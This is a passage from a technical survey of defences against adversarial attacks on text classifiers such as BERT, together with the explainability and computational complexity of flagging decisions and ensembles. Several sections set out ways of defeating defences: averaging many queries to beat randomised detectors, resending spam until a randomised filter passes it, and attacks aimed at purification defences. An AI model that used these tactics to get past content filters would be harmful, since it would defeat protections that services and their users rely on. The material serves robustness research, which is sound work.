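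Spelling correction also did badly against an attacker who knew about it. Li and colleagues tested it on Chinese spam advertisements and film comments. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 63.0% to 75.8% on 1,000 disguised advertisements that real users had written. They then let the TextBugger attack query the corrector and the classifier as one system. For a recurrent network, correction lowered the attack success rate from 75.7% to 73.8% on one task and from 75.9% to 71.6% on the other. The corrected texts showed that the attack had fooled the corrector.

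The users' disguises and TextBugger's edits are different attacks, so the attacker's knowledge of the defence may not fully explain why correction did worse against TextBugger. AdvGraph, a defence developed by Li and colleagues, did better than correction under the same conditions. It gives the classifier information about which characters look or sound alike, and it cut the attack success rate to about 40% on both tasks.

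### Whether randomness protects or only raises the price

Wang and colleagues suspect that RSV does well because its randomness makes it harder for an attack to find good replacements. The image results are a reason for caution, because two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied mainly on randomness, and both fell to 0% accuracy when the attack averaged over many random runs.

The same averaging is possible with text, though it takes more queries. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that a randomised system gives the attacked text $x$ the wrong label. An attacker who sees only labels and submits the text $n$ times can estimate $r(x)$ to within about

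$$\pm 2\sqrt{\frac{r(x)\,(1-r(x))}{n}}.$$

If $r(x)$ is near one half, 100 submissions give an estimate to within 10 percentage points, and 10,000 narrow it to within 1 point. BERT-Attack needs about 454 queries for an undefended IMDb review, so repeating each query 100 times would take 45,400 queries. RSV would need fewer repeats because it already combines 25 copies, which makes its answers vary less. The same texts can still fool the system, but finding them takes more queries.

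Whether the extra work deters attackers depends on how much they gain from a success. Few people would send 45,400 queries to post one fake review, and a service can limit queries per account. But a spammer who finds a wording that works can send it to a million people. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptography also relies on attacks needing a lot of computation, but more than current technology can provide. They don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

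Randomness can help an attacker who can resend a message. A detector without randomness that flags a message once will flag it every time. With a randomised detector, a message that has a 5% chance of passing on each try has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

Repeating the aware attack on RSV with many more copies per query would help show how much of its accuracy comes from noise. A drop in accuracy would mean the noise had been hiding a weakness. In earlier tests of random masking, adding copies made the classifier easier to attack.

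The certificates for SAFER and RanMASK also involve random copies, but the proofs show that, within their limits, they hold even against an attacker who knows the whole method. RanMASK's published figures are a partial exception because they use an approximation.

### Which methods have faced an aware attacker

The table lists the attackers used in published tests of the main text defences. "Whole system" means that an existing attack could query the classifier and the defence together.

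| Method | Attackers in the tests | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Static, including kinds absent from training | None |
| SEPP | Static, aimed at one member | None |
| WDR | Static in the main tests | None |
| TextDefense | Static, but continuing past the decision boundary | None |
| Spelling correction | Whole system | None |
| FGWS | Whole system | None |
| RSV | Whole system | None |
| DiffuseDef | Whole system | None |
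| MaskPure | Whole system | One or two words on AG News, approximate |
| RanMASK | Whole system | One to five words on AG News, approximate |
| SAFER | Whole system | Synonyms from a known table |

SEPP is the only ensemble of different models in the table, but Nguyen-Son and colleagues built every attack against a single classifier. An attacker who knew about the ensemble would try to fool several members at once, so the published results can't show how well SEPP would resist such an attack.

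Researchers have tested DiffuseDef and MaskPure against attacks that could query them, but have not published an attack designed to exploit the way they clean a text. In their June 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed call for testing both methods, and an earlier one that masks words and refills them, against such an attack. On images, Kang, Song and Li have built an attack that computes gradients through the whole cleaning process. Alotaibi and Ahmed ask whether the same approach works on text, and how much of the defences' reported accuracy would remain. They consider the weak testing of attacks against defences the easiest research gap to close of those they identify, because the defences are public and the image work provides a model.

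DiffuseDef is probably easier than MaskPure to audit against attackers who know about it. It cleans hidden states, which vary continuously, so gradients can pass through the denoiser. MaskPure fills its gaps with actual words. Gradients can't pass through those discrete choices, so an auditor would have to approximate their effect.

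## What it means to explain why a text was flagged

Even a detector that withstands determined attackers flags some honest texts, and someone then has to find out why. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as an explanation. People call a model interpretable in at least three senses:

1. A person can follow the model's rule from the input to the verdict.
2. Someone can give a faithful account of a single decision, meaning one that is true of what the model did with that text.
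3. A computer can produce such an account in reasonable time.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a rule that anyone can follow to predict whether someone with a criminal record will be arrested within two years. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Nobody can follow BERT in this way, because each of its predictions depends on more than 100 million numbers.

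It is still possible to explain one of BERT's decisions faithfully. In the film review where an attacker changed "worst" to "tough", hiding "tough" makes the classifier predict "negative" again. This explanation is exactly true of the classifier, and one run is enough to check it, but it leaves out how the classifier uses the word. Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps that mark the parts of an image a network relied on. In one example, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

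Hiding words to find which ones matter can take too long when several matter together. For a 262-word review, hiding each word takes 262 runs and hiding each pair takes another 34,191. No computer could try every combination of words.

An analyst tracing an attack mainly wants to know which words the attacker changed, to recognize the same trick in other messages. A correct list of those words is useful even if the detector flagged the text for some other reason. A user contesting a block needs a faithful account of that one decision. If the service blames a link but would have blocked the message without it, the service has misled the user. European data protection law may not prevent this. Rudin noted in 2018 that it was unclear whether the explanations the law calls for had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

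An engineer fixing a fault has to predict what the model will do with untested texts. A rule would be ideal for this. Without one, the engineer needs faithful explanations of many decisions, so each explanation has to take little compute.

### Naming the altered words

Detectors that measure the effect of single words can give an analyst a list of words the attacker may have changed. In an example from Tuck and Verma, the attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "terrible" in GPS shifts the sentence's representation by 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original. The other two ranked words in the attacked sentence, "film" and "severely", score 0.010 and 0.012.

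They also measured how well each way of ranking words puts the altered ones near the top:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the attacker altered the $i$-th word in the ranking and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the sum that a perfect ranking would get. If a text has two altered words, a ranking that puts them first and third scores 0.92, and one that puts them fifth and tenth scores 0.41.

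Better rankings correlated with more accurate detection for word-level attacks such as BERT-Attack (rank correlation 0.655), but not for DeepWordBug (−0.103).

These correlations don't show that a method that correctly flags a text also identifies the altered words. Each correlation compares 24 combinations of ranking method, dataset and classifier, not individual texts. A quarter of the combinations pick words at random, so part of the correlation reflects that random words are worse for both detecting attacks and identifying altered words. A method can also detect an attack without identifying the altered words. On IMDb, GPS detected DeepWordBug's misspellings almost as well with random words as with the gradient ranking. Few of those random words would have been altered, so an analyst who took the masked words for the attacker's would be wrong about almost all of them.

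The gradient ranking is much more useful. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, its top 20 words included more than 80% of the altered ones when the attacker had changed between one and six words. At least 14 of the 20 words are unaltered in such cases, but a person can check 20 words quickly. Attention rollout found fewer than 40% of the altered words in the most heavily edited reviews.

An accurate list of altered words may not explain why a text was flagged. GPS classifies the text using a recurrent network that processes all the scores in order, and Tuck and Verma didn't test whether the highest-ranked words are the ones that cause it to flag the text.

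### A report for the analyst

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) describes a system that identifies suspicious words, replaces them and generates a report for a security analyst. The following results come from a later version of the paper, titled *Alert-ME*.

The system first computes how much attention the classifier gives each word and how strongly the prediction depends on that attention. Its detector uses only summary statistics of these scores and of the words' frequencies, such as the mean, skew and entropy. If it flags the text, a second classifier looks for the altered words, using features such as how rare each word is, whether it breaks the grammar and whether hiding it changes the label. The system then tries replacements until the label changes and the detector no longer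 flags the text. If it can't achieve both, it alerts a person.

The detector's F1 averages 89.7 over four datasets and two classifiers, with false positive rates of 8.0% to 17.5%. The word finder is much weaker, missing 32% to 47% of the altered words and wrongly marking 13% to 26% of the others. The median IMDb film review has 161 words. If ten of them were altered, the system would mark about six of those ten and 40 unaltered words, at the rates for BERT on that dataset.

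In a sample report on a review of a Kevin Costner film, the list of suspect words has about 40 entries, including the names "Costner" and "Kutcher". The system changed "wondrous" to "marvellous", but also "sea" to "ocean" and "sequential" to "computation", so the repaired review mentions a "marvellous ocean rescue computation". The classifier labels this version with 99.6% confidence. An analyst can see that "sequential" was odd, but can't tell from the report which of the many replacements changed the label.

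The list of words doesn't explain the flag either. The detector flagged the review because of summary statistics, and a separate classifier picked the words afterwards. This matters little to an analyst who is looking for the attacker's edits. But a user who asked why the system had blocked a message would get words picked by a model that didn't make the decision.

Sabir and colleagues also counted how often the system alerts a person. They used 500 unaltered texts and 500 texts attacked with TextFooler from each of two datasets, with BERT as the classifier:

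| Texts | Flagged | Alerts | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, unaltered | 10.2% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| IMDb, attacked | 82.4% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| AG News, unaltered | 4.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| AG News, attacked | 91.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |

The researchers take the small number of alerts as a sign that analysts would have little extra work, but it also means analysts would see hardly any of the mistakes. The four tests produced 137 wrong labels and seven alerts, so at least 130 errors raised no alert. Part of the reason is that the system can only raise an alert about a text it has flagged, and it failed to flag 88 of the 500 attacked IMDb reviews.

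Alerts must have been more common in a broader test with seven attacks. Counting an alert as a correct outcome raised average accuracy in that test from 84% to 89%, so at least 5% of the texts must have produced alerts. Sabir and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully assessed how useful the reports are in practice.

### Written reasons

In *ExplainableGuard*, a language model cleans a text and explains its edits. These explanations are easier to read than a list of words. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it describes what led to the decision. A plausible explanation need not be faithful, because a language model may be able to write a sensible justification for an edit it made for a different reason.

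The paper tests only whether the explanations are plausible. Two annotators used a five-point scale to rate the explanations for 40 texts that the system had defended successfully. They also rated explanations from a version of the system without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning raised the average clarity score from 2.99 to 4.09 but lowered the average conciseness score from 3.62 to 3.23.

The paper also reports that trust in the defence rose from 42.5% of the texts to 72.5%. But it counts a text as trusted if either annotator would deploy the defence on similar inputs, so each annotator may on average have said yes to as few as 36% of the texts. With the defence, 30% of attacks on IMDb reviews still succeeded, compared with 39% without it. Nobody rated the explanations for failed repairs, which might be just as clear as those for successful ones.

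Two of the paper's examples show that a clear explanation can be wrong. In one, the system corrected "gurl" to "girl" and explained the misspelling as a likely attempt to get past child-safety filters, but the attack was meant to make GPT-3.5 misjudge whether one sentence follows from another. In the other, the system corrected "gaol" to "goal" and called the two words homophones, but "gaol" sounds like "jail". Both repairs were right, and an annotator could easily find both explanations clear.

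Errors like these don't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because the model may have based its decision on the same mistakes. Testing faithfulness would require changing the input. If "gurl" is the reason for the flag, correcting the spelling should remove the flag, and changing unrelated words should not.

### The case that ensembles give up interpretability

If a single detector is this hard to explain, an ensemble might be expected to be worse. The claim that ensembles trade interpretability for robustness rests on four premises:

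1. A single model can be interpretable.
2. A combination of such models is not.
3. The combination is more robust than its members.
4. No interpretable model is equally robust.

The classic comparison is between decision trees and random forests. A decision tree sorts cases using a series of simple questions, and a random forest combines the votes of 50 or 100 slightly different trees. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One question singled out a particular district, and a judge remarked afterwards that the people there had been dragging their feet. Nobody could read a vote of 100 trees that way, but on a dataset of letters of the alphabet, a single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and a forest only 3.4%.

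These results support the first two premises for trees, but they concern accuracy on ordinary data, with no attacker. The evidence that ensembles are more robust is mixed. In the MODEF tests on handwritten digits, for example, the ensemble of three checkers handled barely more attacks than its best member alone.

Rudin disputes the idea that the best models have to be complicated. On data from a Florida county, the arrest rule with three conditions did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin considers the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth for structured data (tables of meaningful features such as age and number of offences).

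Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains this with Breiman's observation that many different models often have about the same error rate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When outcomes are noisy, more models are about equally good, and a large enough set of such models is likely to include some simple ones.

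This argument doesn't help much with raw text, because Rudin counts language among the problems with little noise, where complex neural networks do best. But many detectors don't take raw text as input. WDR takes a sorted list of scores, and a support vector machine did almost as well on that list as XGBoost, which fits the pattern Rudin describes for structured data. TextDefense flags a text when a single number exceeds a threshold. A person can follow that rule, but not the classifier that supplies the word scores.

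Rudin also argues that explaining a complicated model afterwards is no substitute for using a simple one. A completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even when it agrees, it may rely on different features. For example, an explanation of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record might cite race, which the model doesn't use, because race is correlated with both.

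This is a strong objection to using a simple model in place of a complicated one on every input. It is weaker against a statement about one decision, such as the effect of hiding the word "tough", because that statement can be exactly true without describing the rest of the classifier.

### One message, three reasons

Suppose three spam filters read the message "Urgent: claim your prize at this link". One flags it because of "urgent", another because of "prize" and another because of "link". Each filter would let the message through if its word were missing. Why the ensemble blocks the message then depends on the voting rule:

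| The ensemble blocks if | After removing one of the three words | Removals needed to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags | Still blocked | All three words |
| A majority flags | Still blocked | Any two words |
| All three flag | Gets through | Any one word |

Under majority voting, "prize" faithfully explains one filter's decision but is misleading as an explanation of the ensemble's. If a user deletes the word and resends the message, it will be blocked again. If a word's attribution is measured by removing only that word, all three words score zero, even though together they are the whole reason for the block.

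Voting hinders TextFooler in the same way, because the attack cannot rank words by their effect if the majority vote stays the same whichever word is deleted. A user outside the service who tries to work out why a text was flagged has the same problem. Robustness and explanation conflict to that extent, but an analyst inside the service can avoid the conflict by looking at each filter separately.

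The conflict is also smaller than the comparison with trees suggests if the members are transformers such as BERT. Combining simple models such as Breiman's trees loses the readable rule that each one had, but deep networks, which Rudin calls black boxes, have no such rule to lose. The voting rule is the one part of a transformer ensemble that everyone can follow. The ensemble can still lose a faithful account of a decision, or a fast way to compute one. Removing each word in turn takes five times as many runs with five models as with one, which is often practical, but questions about combinations of words can become far harder to answer for an ensemble than for its members.

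Disagreement between members can also be informative. When an attack on the review of *Caddyshack II* changed the CNN's prediction, SEPP's other four classifiers still predicted "negative". An analyst could infer from this disagreement that the attacker had probably targeted the CNN, which the CNN's output alone wouldn't reveal.

Ensemble members that give different reasons don't necessarily contradict each other. Researchers studying 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, picked four variables as important. Others repeated the selection on 500 random resamples of the data, found that none of the four appeared in more than 60% of them, and concluded that the selection couldn't be taken too seriously. Breiman later reanalysed the data with a random forest, which singled out two variables. Either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they carried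 almost the same information. A model that used one had little need for the other, so each was often left out of the repeated selections.

Breiman gives forests an F for interpretability, but he doesn't conclude that people should avoid them. The forest was wrong about 12.3% of the patients, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression, which doctors find easier to read. Logistic regression also pointed to two other variables, and its error rate rose to 22.9% when it used only those two. In this case, the model that was harder to read gave more reliable information about which variables mattered.

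In the spam example, "prize" and "claim" might be interchangeable in the same way, since they often appear together. An engineer could check by retraining the filter without "prize". If its accuracy stays the same, other words carry the same information, and it doesn't much matter which of them the filter reports.

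## When an ensemble is computationally harder to explain than its members

Nobody can try every combination of words in a long text, but some models allow shortcuts. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examined whether these shortcuts still work when several models vote, and found that this depends on the type of model.

They use a measure called computational interpretability, which *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) introduced. A type of model is interpretable in this sense if a computer can answer questions about its decisions efficiently, whether or not a person could follow the model. By this measure, the 2020 paper found decision trees and linear models more interpretable than neural networks, which agrees with common opinion. (A linear model adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total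 with a threshold.)

### Five questions about one blocked message

Take a spam filter that looks for three words. "Prize" is worth two points, "urgent" and "link" are worth one point each, and the filter blocks any message with at least three points. A message with all three words has four points, so the filter blocks it. Bassan and colleagues study five questions about such decisions:

| Question | Answer for this message |
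|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason: does a given set of words fix the decision, whether or not the other words are present? | "Prize" and "urgent" do. "Urgent" and "link" don't. |
| Smallest sufficient reason: how few words can fix the decision? | Two |
| Smallest change: how few words must change to flip the decision? | One ("prize") |
| Count completions: if a given set of words stays, what share of all possible versions gets the same decision? | 75% for "prize", 50% for "urgent" |
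| Shapley values: how much does each word contribute on average? | 0.46 for "prize", 0.08 for each of the others |

In symbols, a set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision $f(x)$ if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad\text{for every } z,$$

where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take their values from $z$.

Shapley values come from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the filter blocks a message if the words in $S$ are present and each of the others is there at random. With $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

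$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

This is the average amount by which word $i$ raises the probability when the words are fixed one at a time in random order. If each word is present half the time, the filter blocks three of the eight possible messages, so $v$ starts at 0.375. It reaches 1 when all three words are fixed, and the three Shapley values add up to the difference, 0.625.

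Shapley values can reveal contributions that removing single words misses. In the earlier example of three filters that vote by majority, each word scores zero when removed alone but has a Shapley value of 1/6.

If each word can be present or absent, three words give eight possible messages, and a computer can answer all five questions by checking them. A 262-word review has about $10^{79}$ versions.

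### What "hard" means

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The yes-or-no problems of this kind make up the class P. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. For example, you can prove that changing five words would get a message past a filter by naming the changes and running the filter once. Finding those changes may take much longer.

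A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Checking a sufficient reason can be just as hard, although the answer that can be proved quickly is "no", since one exception refutes the claim. Finding the smallest sufficient reason can require searching through sets of words and, for each set, through possible exceptions. Computer scientists believe that this problem is harder still, and that exact counting is harder than either.

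These results matter only if P and NP differ, which would mean that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that they do differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI had just released AI proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had long considered a warm-up for it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, describe speculation about unpublished results. If P and NP turned out to be equal, much of modern encryption would be at risk.

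A problem can also be hard because of one quantity, such as the number of models in the ensemble. If the problem is NP-hard even with two models, it remains NP-hard when a developer cuts the ensemble from 20 models to two. If it instead takes about $n^k$ steps for $k$ models, it is tractable for any fixed $k$, but the time grows quickly with $k$.

### Why a vote removes the shortcuts

For a single linear model, one calculation is enough to check a sufficient reason. In the example, the check for "prize" and "urgent" removes every other word that adds points. The message still has three points, so the filter catches every version that keeps both words. The smallest sufficient reason is also easy to find, by fixing words in order from most points to fewest until the rest can't change the decision.

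A decision tree allows a different shortcut. Each path through its questions ends in a leaf that gives the decision. We can check whether a set of fixed words is a sufficient reason for blocking by following every path compatible with those words. The set is sufficient if all of these paths end in "block".

An ensemble of linear models has no single worst case to check, because removing a word may make one model less likely to block a message and another more likely. Checking an ensemble of trees requires combining every path in one tree with the compatible paths in the others.

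The next table shows the effect on all five questions. "Hard" means NP-hard, or coNP-hard for problems where one counterexample is enough to decide the answer. "Nested" means harder still, requiring a search within a search. "Counting" means as hard as the hardest counting problems.

| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Linear ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
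| Smallest change | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Nested | Fast | Nested |
| Count completions | Fast | Counting | Counting | Counting |
| Shapley values | Fast | Counting | Counting | Counting |

For trees, the ensemble is harder to explain on every question. For linear models, the table shows no gap for counting and Shapley values because both are hard even for one model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) also found that exact Shapley values can be intractable for linear and logistic regression, depending on the distribution of the data. The gap reappears if all the weights are small whole numbers. Bassan and colleagues prove that both can then be computed quickly for a single linear model, because a computer can tabulate its possible totals, but not for ensembles in general.

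The proof for large ensembles turns a majority vote into an "any" rule. Suppose $n$ filters each flag one pattern of words and $n-1$ dummy filters flag everything. A majority of the $2n-1$ filters is $n$, and the dummies always supply $n-1$ of those votes, so the ensemble blocks a message whenever at least one real filter flags it.

Let there be three real filters with these patterns:

- "link" is present
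- "link" is absent and "prize" is present
- both words are absent

Every message fits one of the patterns, so the ensemble blocks everything, and the empty set of words is a sufficient reason for blocking a message. Nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether hundreds of patterns over hundreds of words cover every message.

This remains true even if no pattern involves more than three words. A tree with four leaves can check such a pattern, so making the trees smaller doesn't solve the problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard for ensembles of very small trees, linear models or networks, as long as the ensemble can have many members. For the smallest sufficient reason, they also had to repair an earlier argument about random forests, which had overlooked some of the features a sufficient reason could contain.

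### Two linear models are enough

Linear models lose their shortcut as soon as there are two of them. Give each word a whole number of points $z_i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and choose a target $T$. One model flags a message if

$$\sum_i z_i x_i < T,$$

and the other flags it if

$$\sum_i z_i x_i > T.$$

Bassan and colleagues count a tie as a "yes", so one vote from the two models is enough for the ensemble to flag a message. It therefore flags every message except those with exactly $T$ points.

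An empty message has no points, so the ensemble flags it. Finding out whether adding words could change that decision requires determining whether any set of words has points that add up to exactly $T$. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

Suppose "urgent" is worth 4 points, "prize" 7 and "link" 12. The possible totals are 0, 4, 7, 11, 12, 16, 19 and 23. If $T$ is 10, the ensemble flags every message. If $T$ is 11, a message with "urgent" and "prize" but not "link" gets through. With 60 words there are about $10^{18}$ combinations to consider. (The result doesn't depend on how the ensemble handles ties. If a tie counted as a "no", one model could flag totals of at least $T$ and the other totals of at most $T$, and the ensemble would flag only messages with exactly $T$ points.)

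The same construction makes both the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason hard to find. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find because asking whether zero words are enough is the subset-sum question again. With five linear models, finding it reaches the "nested" level of difficulty. Allowing other types of model doesn't make an ensemble easier to explain if it can still contain two linear models.

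However, this proof needs weights with many digits. If two linear models have whole-number weights between −100 and 100, a 262-word text has at most about 690 million pairs of totals, no matter how many versions of the text there are. A computer can store a table with one yes-or-no entry for each pair in under 100 megabytes and use it to check a sufficient reason exactly. A developer could round the weights to make this possible, but the answer would be exact only for the rounded models. The table also grows by a factor of about 26,000 with each additional model, so this works only for very small ensembles.

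### A few trees are manageable, but 29 may not be

Decision trees are different because any text ends at exactly one leaf in each tree. A program can go through every combination of leaves instead of every version of the text. It discards impossible combinations, such as a path that requires "prize" to be present paired with one that requires it to be absent, and computes the vote for the rest.

If there are $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most

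$$m^k$$

combinations. Three trees with eight leaves have at most 512, no matter how long the text is. The combinations also don't overlap, so a program can add up their probabilities to count completions or compute Shapley values. For any fixed number of trees, this makes every question tractable except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. A weaker version of that question, finding a sufficient reason from which no word can be dropped, is tractable too.

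*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies similar questions for trees, lists and sets of if-then rules, and ensembles of these. It argues that such results matter because they determine which explanation methods can work on real systems, and regulations such as the EU's AI Act now require explanations.

WDR, the detector that measures how a classifier reacts when single words are removed, shows how little "tractable" can mean in practice. Its XGBoost model has 29 trees, each at most three decisions deep and therefore with at most eight leaves. The number of combinations is at most

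$$8^{29} = 2^{87} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{26}.$$

Going through every combination at a billion per second would take about five billion years. Theorists still put this case in their most favourable category, because the number of combinations doesn't grow with the number of features when the numbers of trees and leaves are fixed.

The figure is an upper limit on the work for one method, so it doesn't prove that WDR's detector is hard to explain. Most of the combinations could be impossible. Trees with at most eight leaves contain at most seven decisions each, so the whole detector compares scores with at most 203 thresholds. If all of these applied to just three of the scores, they would divide the possible inputs into at most about 324,000 regions, which a computer could check almost instantly. The real number depends on which scores the trees use. WDR sorts its scores, which probably reduces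 the number further by ruling out regions where the scores are out of order. Researchers also translate tree ensembles into logical formulas for general-purpose solvers, which can rule out many combinations at once.

Bassan and colleagues recommend using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones if explanations matter. WDR's 29 trees have up to 232 leaves in total. Four trees with 58 leaves each have the same total but only about 11 million combinations of leaves. However, four such trees might not detect attacks as well, and a person might find a tree with 58 leaves harder to read than one with eight.

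Even a complete explanation of WDR's trees would be in terms of scores, such as "the lowest score was below −1", that come from the target classifier, usually a neural network.

### Combining neural networks adds no such gap

Bassan and colleagues found no gap of this kind between neural networks and their ensembles. An ensemble of networks can be rewritten as one network, in three steps:

1. Place the networks side by side, with no connections between them.
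2. Add layers that pass their input on unchanged to the shorter networks, so that all of them have the same number of layers.
3. Add a final layer that combines the outputs according to the voting rule.

The new network makes the same decisions as the ensemble and is roughly as large as all the members combined. Any efficient method for explaining single networks would therefore also be efficient for ensembles of networks. Such a method probably doesn't exist for the five questions, because all five are already hard for one network.

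The proof covers fully connected networks with a standard activation function, not transformers such as BERT. But five transformers combined by a vote also form one larger network, even if its architecture isn't exactly BERT's. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that combining transformers creates the kind of gap that appears with trees. SEPP, for example, compares the predictions of five neural networks, each of which would already be hard to explain exactly on its own.

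An ensemble can take longer to explain than its members even when there is no complexity gap between them. Suppose an exact method takes $2^s$ steps to explain a network of size $s$. Explaining a network of size 10 takes about 1,000 steps, but explaining an ensemble of five, with a total size of 50, takes about $10^{15}$. Both problems belong to the same complexity class because the class describes only how the time grows with size.

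### Exact answers and approximate ones

The hardness results concern the worst case. A developer is unlikely to train an ensemble in which almost half the members flag everything, or two linear models that disagree about every total except one. If P and NP differ, the proofs show that no fast method can handle every ensemble, but a method could still be fast on most of the ensembles people use. Bassan and colleagues report no running times, so their paper can't show how common the difficult cases are.

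The hardness results also concern exact answers. Counting completions exactly may be infeasible for a large ensemble, but a program can run the ensemble on 1,000 random versions of the text and estimate the share to within about three percentage points. This takes 1,000 runs of each member, regardless of how the members interact. The estimate is usually good enough for an engineer who wants to know roughly how much a word matters.

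Sampling is much less useful for proving that a set of words is a sufficient reason. If one version in a million escapes the filter, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time, and that version may be the one an attacker is looking for. An exact proof of sufficiency is closely related to the certificates for RanMASK and SAFER, which also guarantee that certain changes can't alter a decision.

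An ensemble can be hard to explain exactly and still be easy to fool, because an attacker doesn't need to find the smallest change that flips its label. TextFooler succeeds with any change that flips the label and that a reader will accept.

Sufficient reasons can also be too strict for text. The definition covers every combination of the remaining words, including many that aren't English, so a set of words may fail the test only because of a meaningless message nobody would send. Shapley values have a similar problem in this analysis because it assumes that words occur independently, although "claim" and "prize" often appear together. Bassan and colleagues suggest restricting the definitions to realistic inputs as a possible extension.

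None of the results involve human readers. A decision tree with 100,000 leaves counts as interpretable for most of the five questions because a computer can search it quickly, but nobody could read it. A sufficient reason for one of its decisions might be a list of 15 words, and the theorems don't show whether that list would help a user who wants to know why a filter blocked a message.

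## Getting explanations back out of an ensemble

An exact explanation of an ensemble can be infeasible to compute, but some ensembles already compute most of what a good approximation needs. Random-masking ensembles such as RanMASK classify many copies of a text, each with different words hidden, so their votes contain evidence about which words matter. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) turns those votes into a score for each word.

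### Word scores from the votes

Suppose a text has $d$ words, each copy keeps a random set $z$ of $k$ words, and $\hat{y}$ is the label that wins the vote. EnsembleSHAP splits each winning vote equally among the $k$ words in that copy and gives nothing to the hidden ones. The average score of word $i$ is therefore

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\,P\big(i \in z \text{ and } F(z) = \hat{y}\big),$$

where $F(z)$ is the classifier's label for the copy. A given word is in a share $k/d$ of the copies, so this equals

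$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,P\big(F(z)=\hat{y} \mid i \in z\big).$$

A word's score is the share of the copies containing it that voted for the winner, divided by $d$. The scores of all the words add up to the winner's share of the vote.

If each copy of the five-word message "Urgent prize at this link" keeps two words, a classifier that flags any copy containing "urgent" or "prize" will flag seven of the ten possible copies. "Urgent" and "prize" score 0.2 each and the other three words score 0.1 each, for a total of 0.7. "At" has no influence on the classifier and scores 0.1 only because it appears in copies with "urgent" or "prize". The scores are therefore useful for ranking words but not for finding which ones had no effect. Wang and Jia prove that Shapley values for the ensemble would give the same ranking.

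Computing Shapley values for the ensemble directly would be much slower. If the direct computation tries 1,000 altered versions of the text and the ensemble needs 1,000 copies of each, the classifier would have to run a million times. EnsembleSHAP reuses the votes and adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text.

Wang and Jia tested it on a RanMASK ensemble that used BERT to classify 1,000 copies of each text, with 80% of the words dropped from each copy. They deleted the highest-scoring words and counted how often the ensemble's label changed. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed when they deleted 20% of the words. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered texts.

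| Texts | Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | EnsembleSHAP | 60.5 | 74.5 | 41.0 |
| Unaltered | Shapley values | 53.0 | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| Unaltered | LIME | 14.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| TextFooler | EnsembleSHAP | 88.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| TextFooler | Shapley values | 84.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| TextFooler | LIME | 16.0 | 33.5 | 26.5 |

The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia, to save computation, applied the other two methods to the single classifier rather than the ensemble being tested. ContextCite, a stronger method that they also applied to the single classifier, came much closer. In a separate test on unaltered texts, it tied with EnsembleSHAP at 68% on SST-2 and scored 60% on IMDb, where EnsembleSHAP scored 70%. The higher figures for attacked texts don't necessarily mean better explanations, since attacked texts tend to lie near the decision boundary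 and change label easily.

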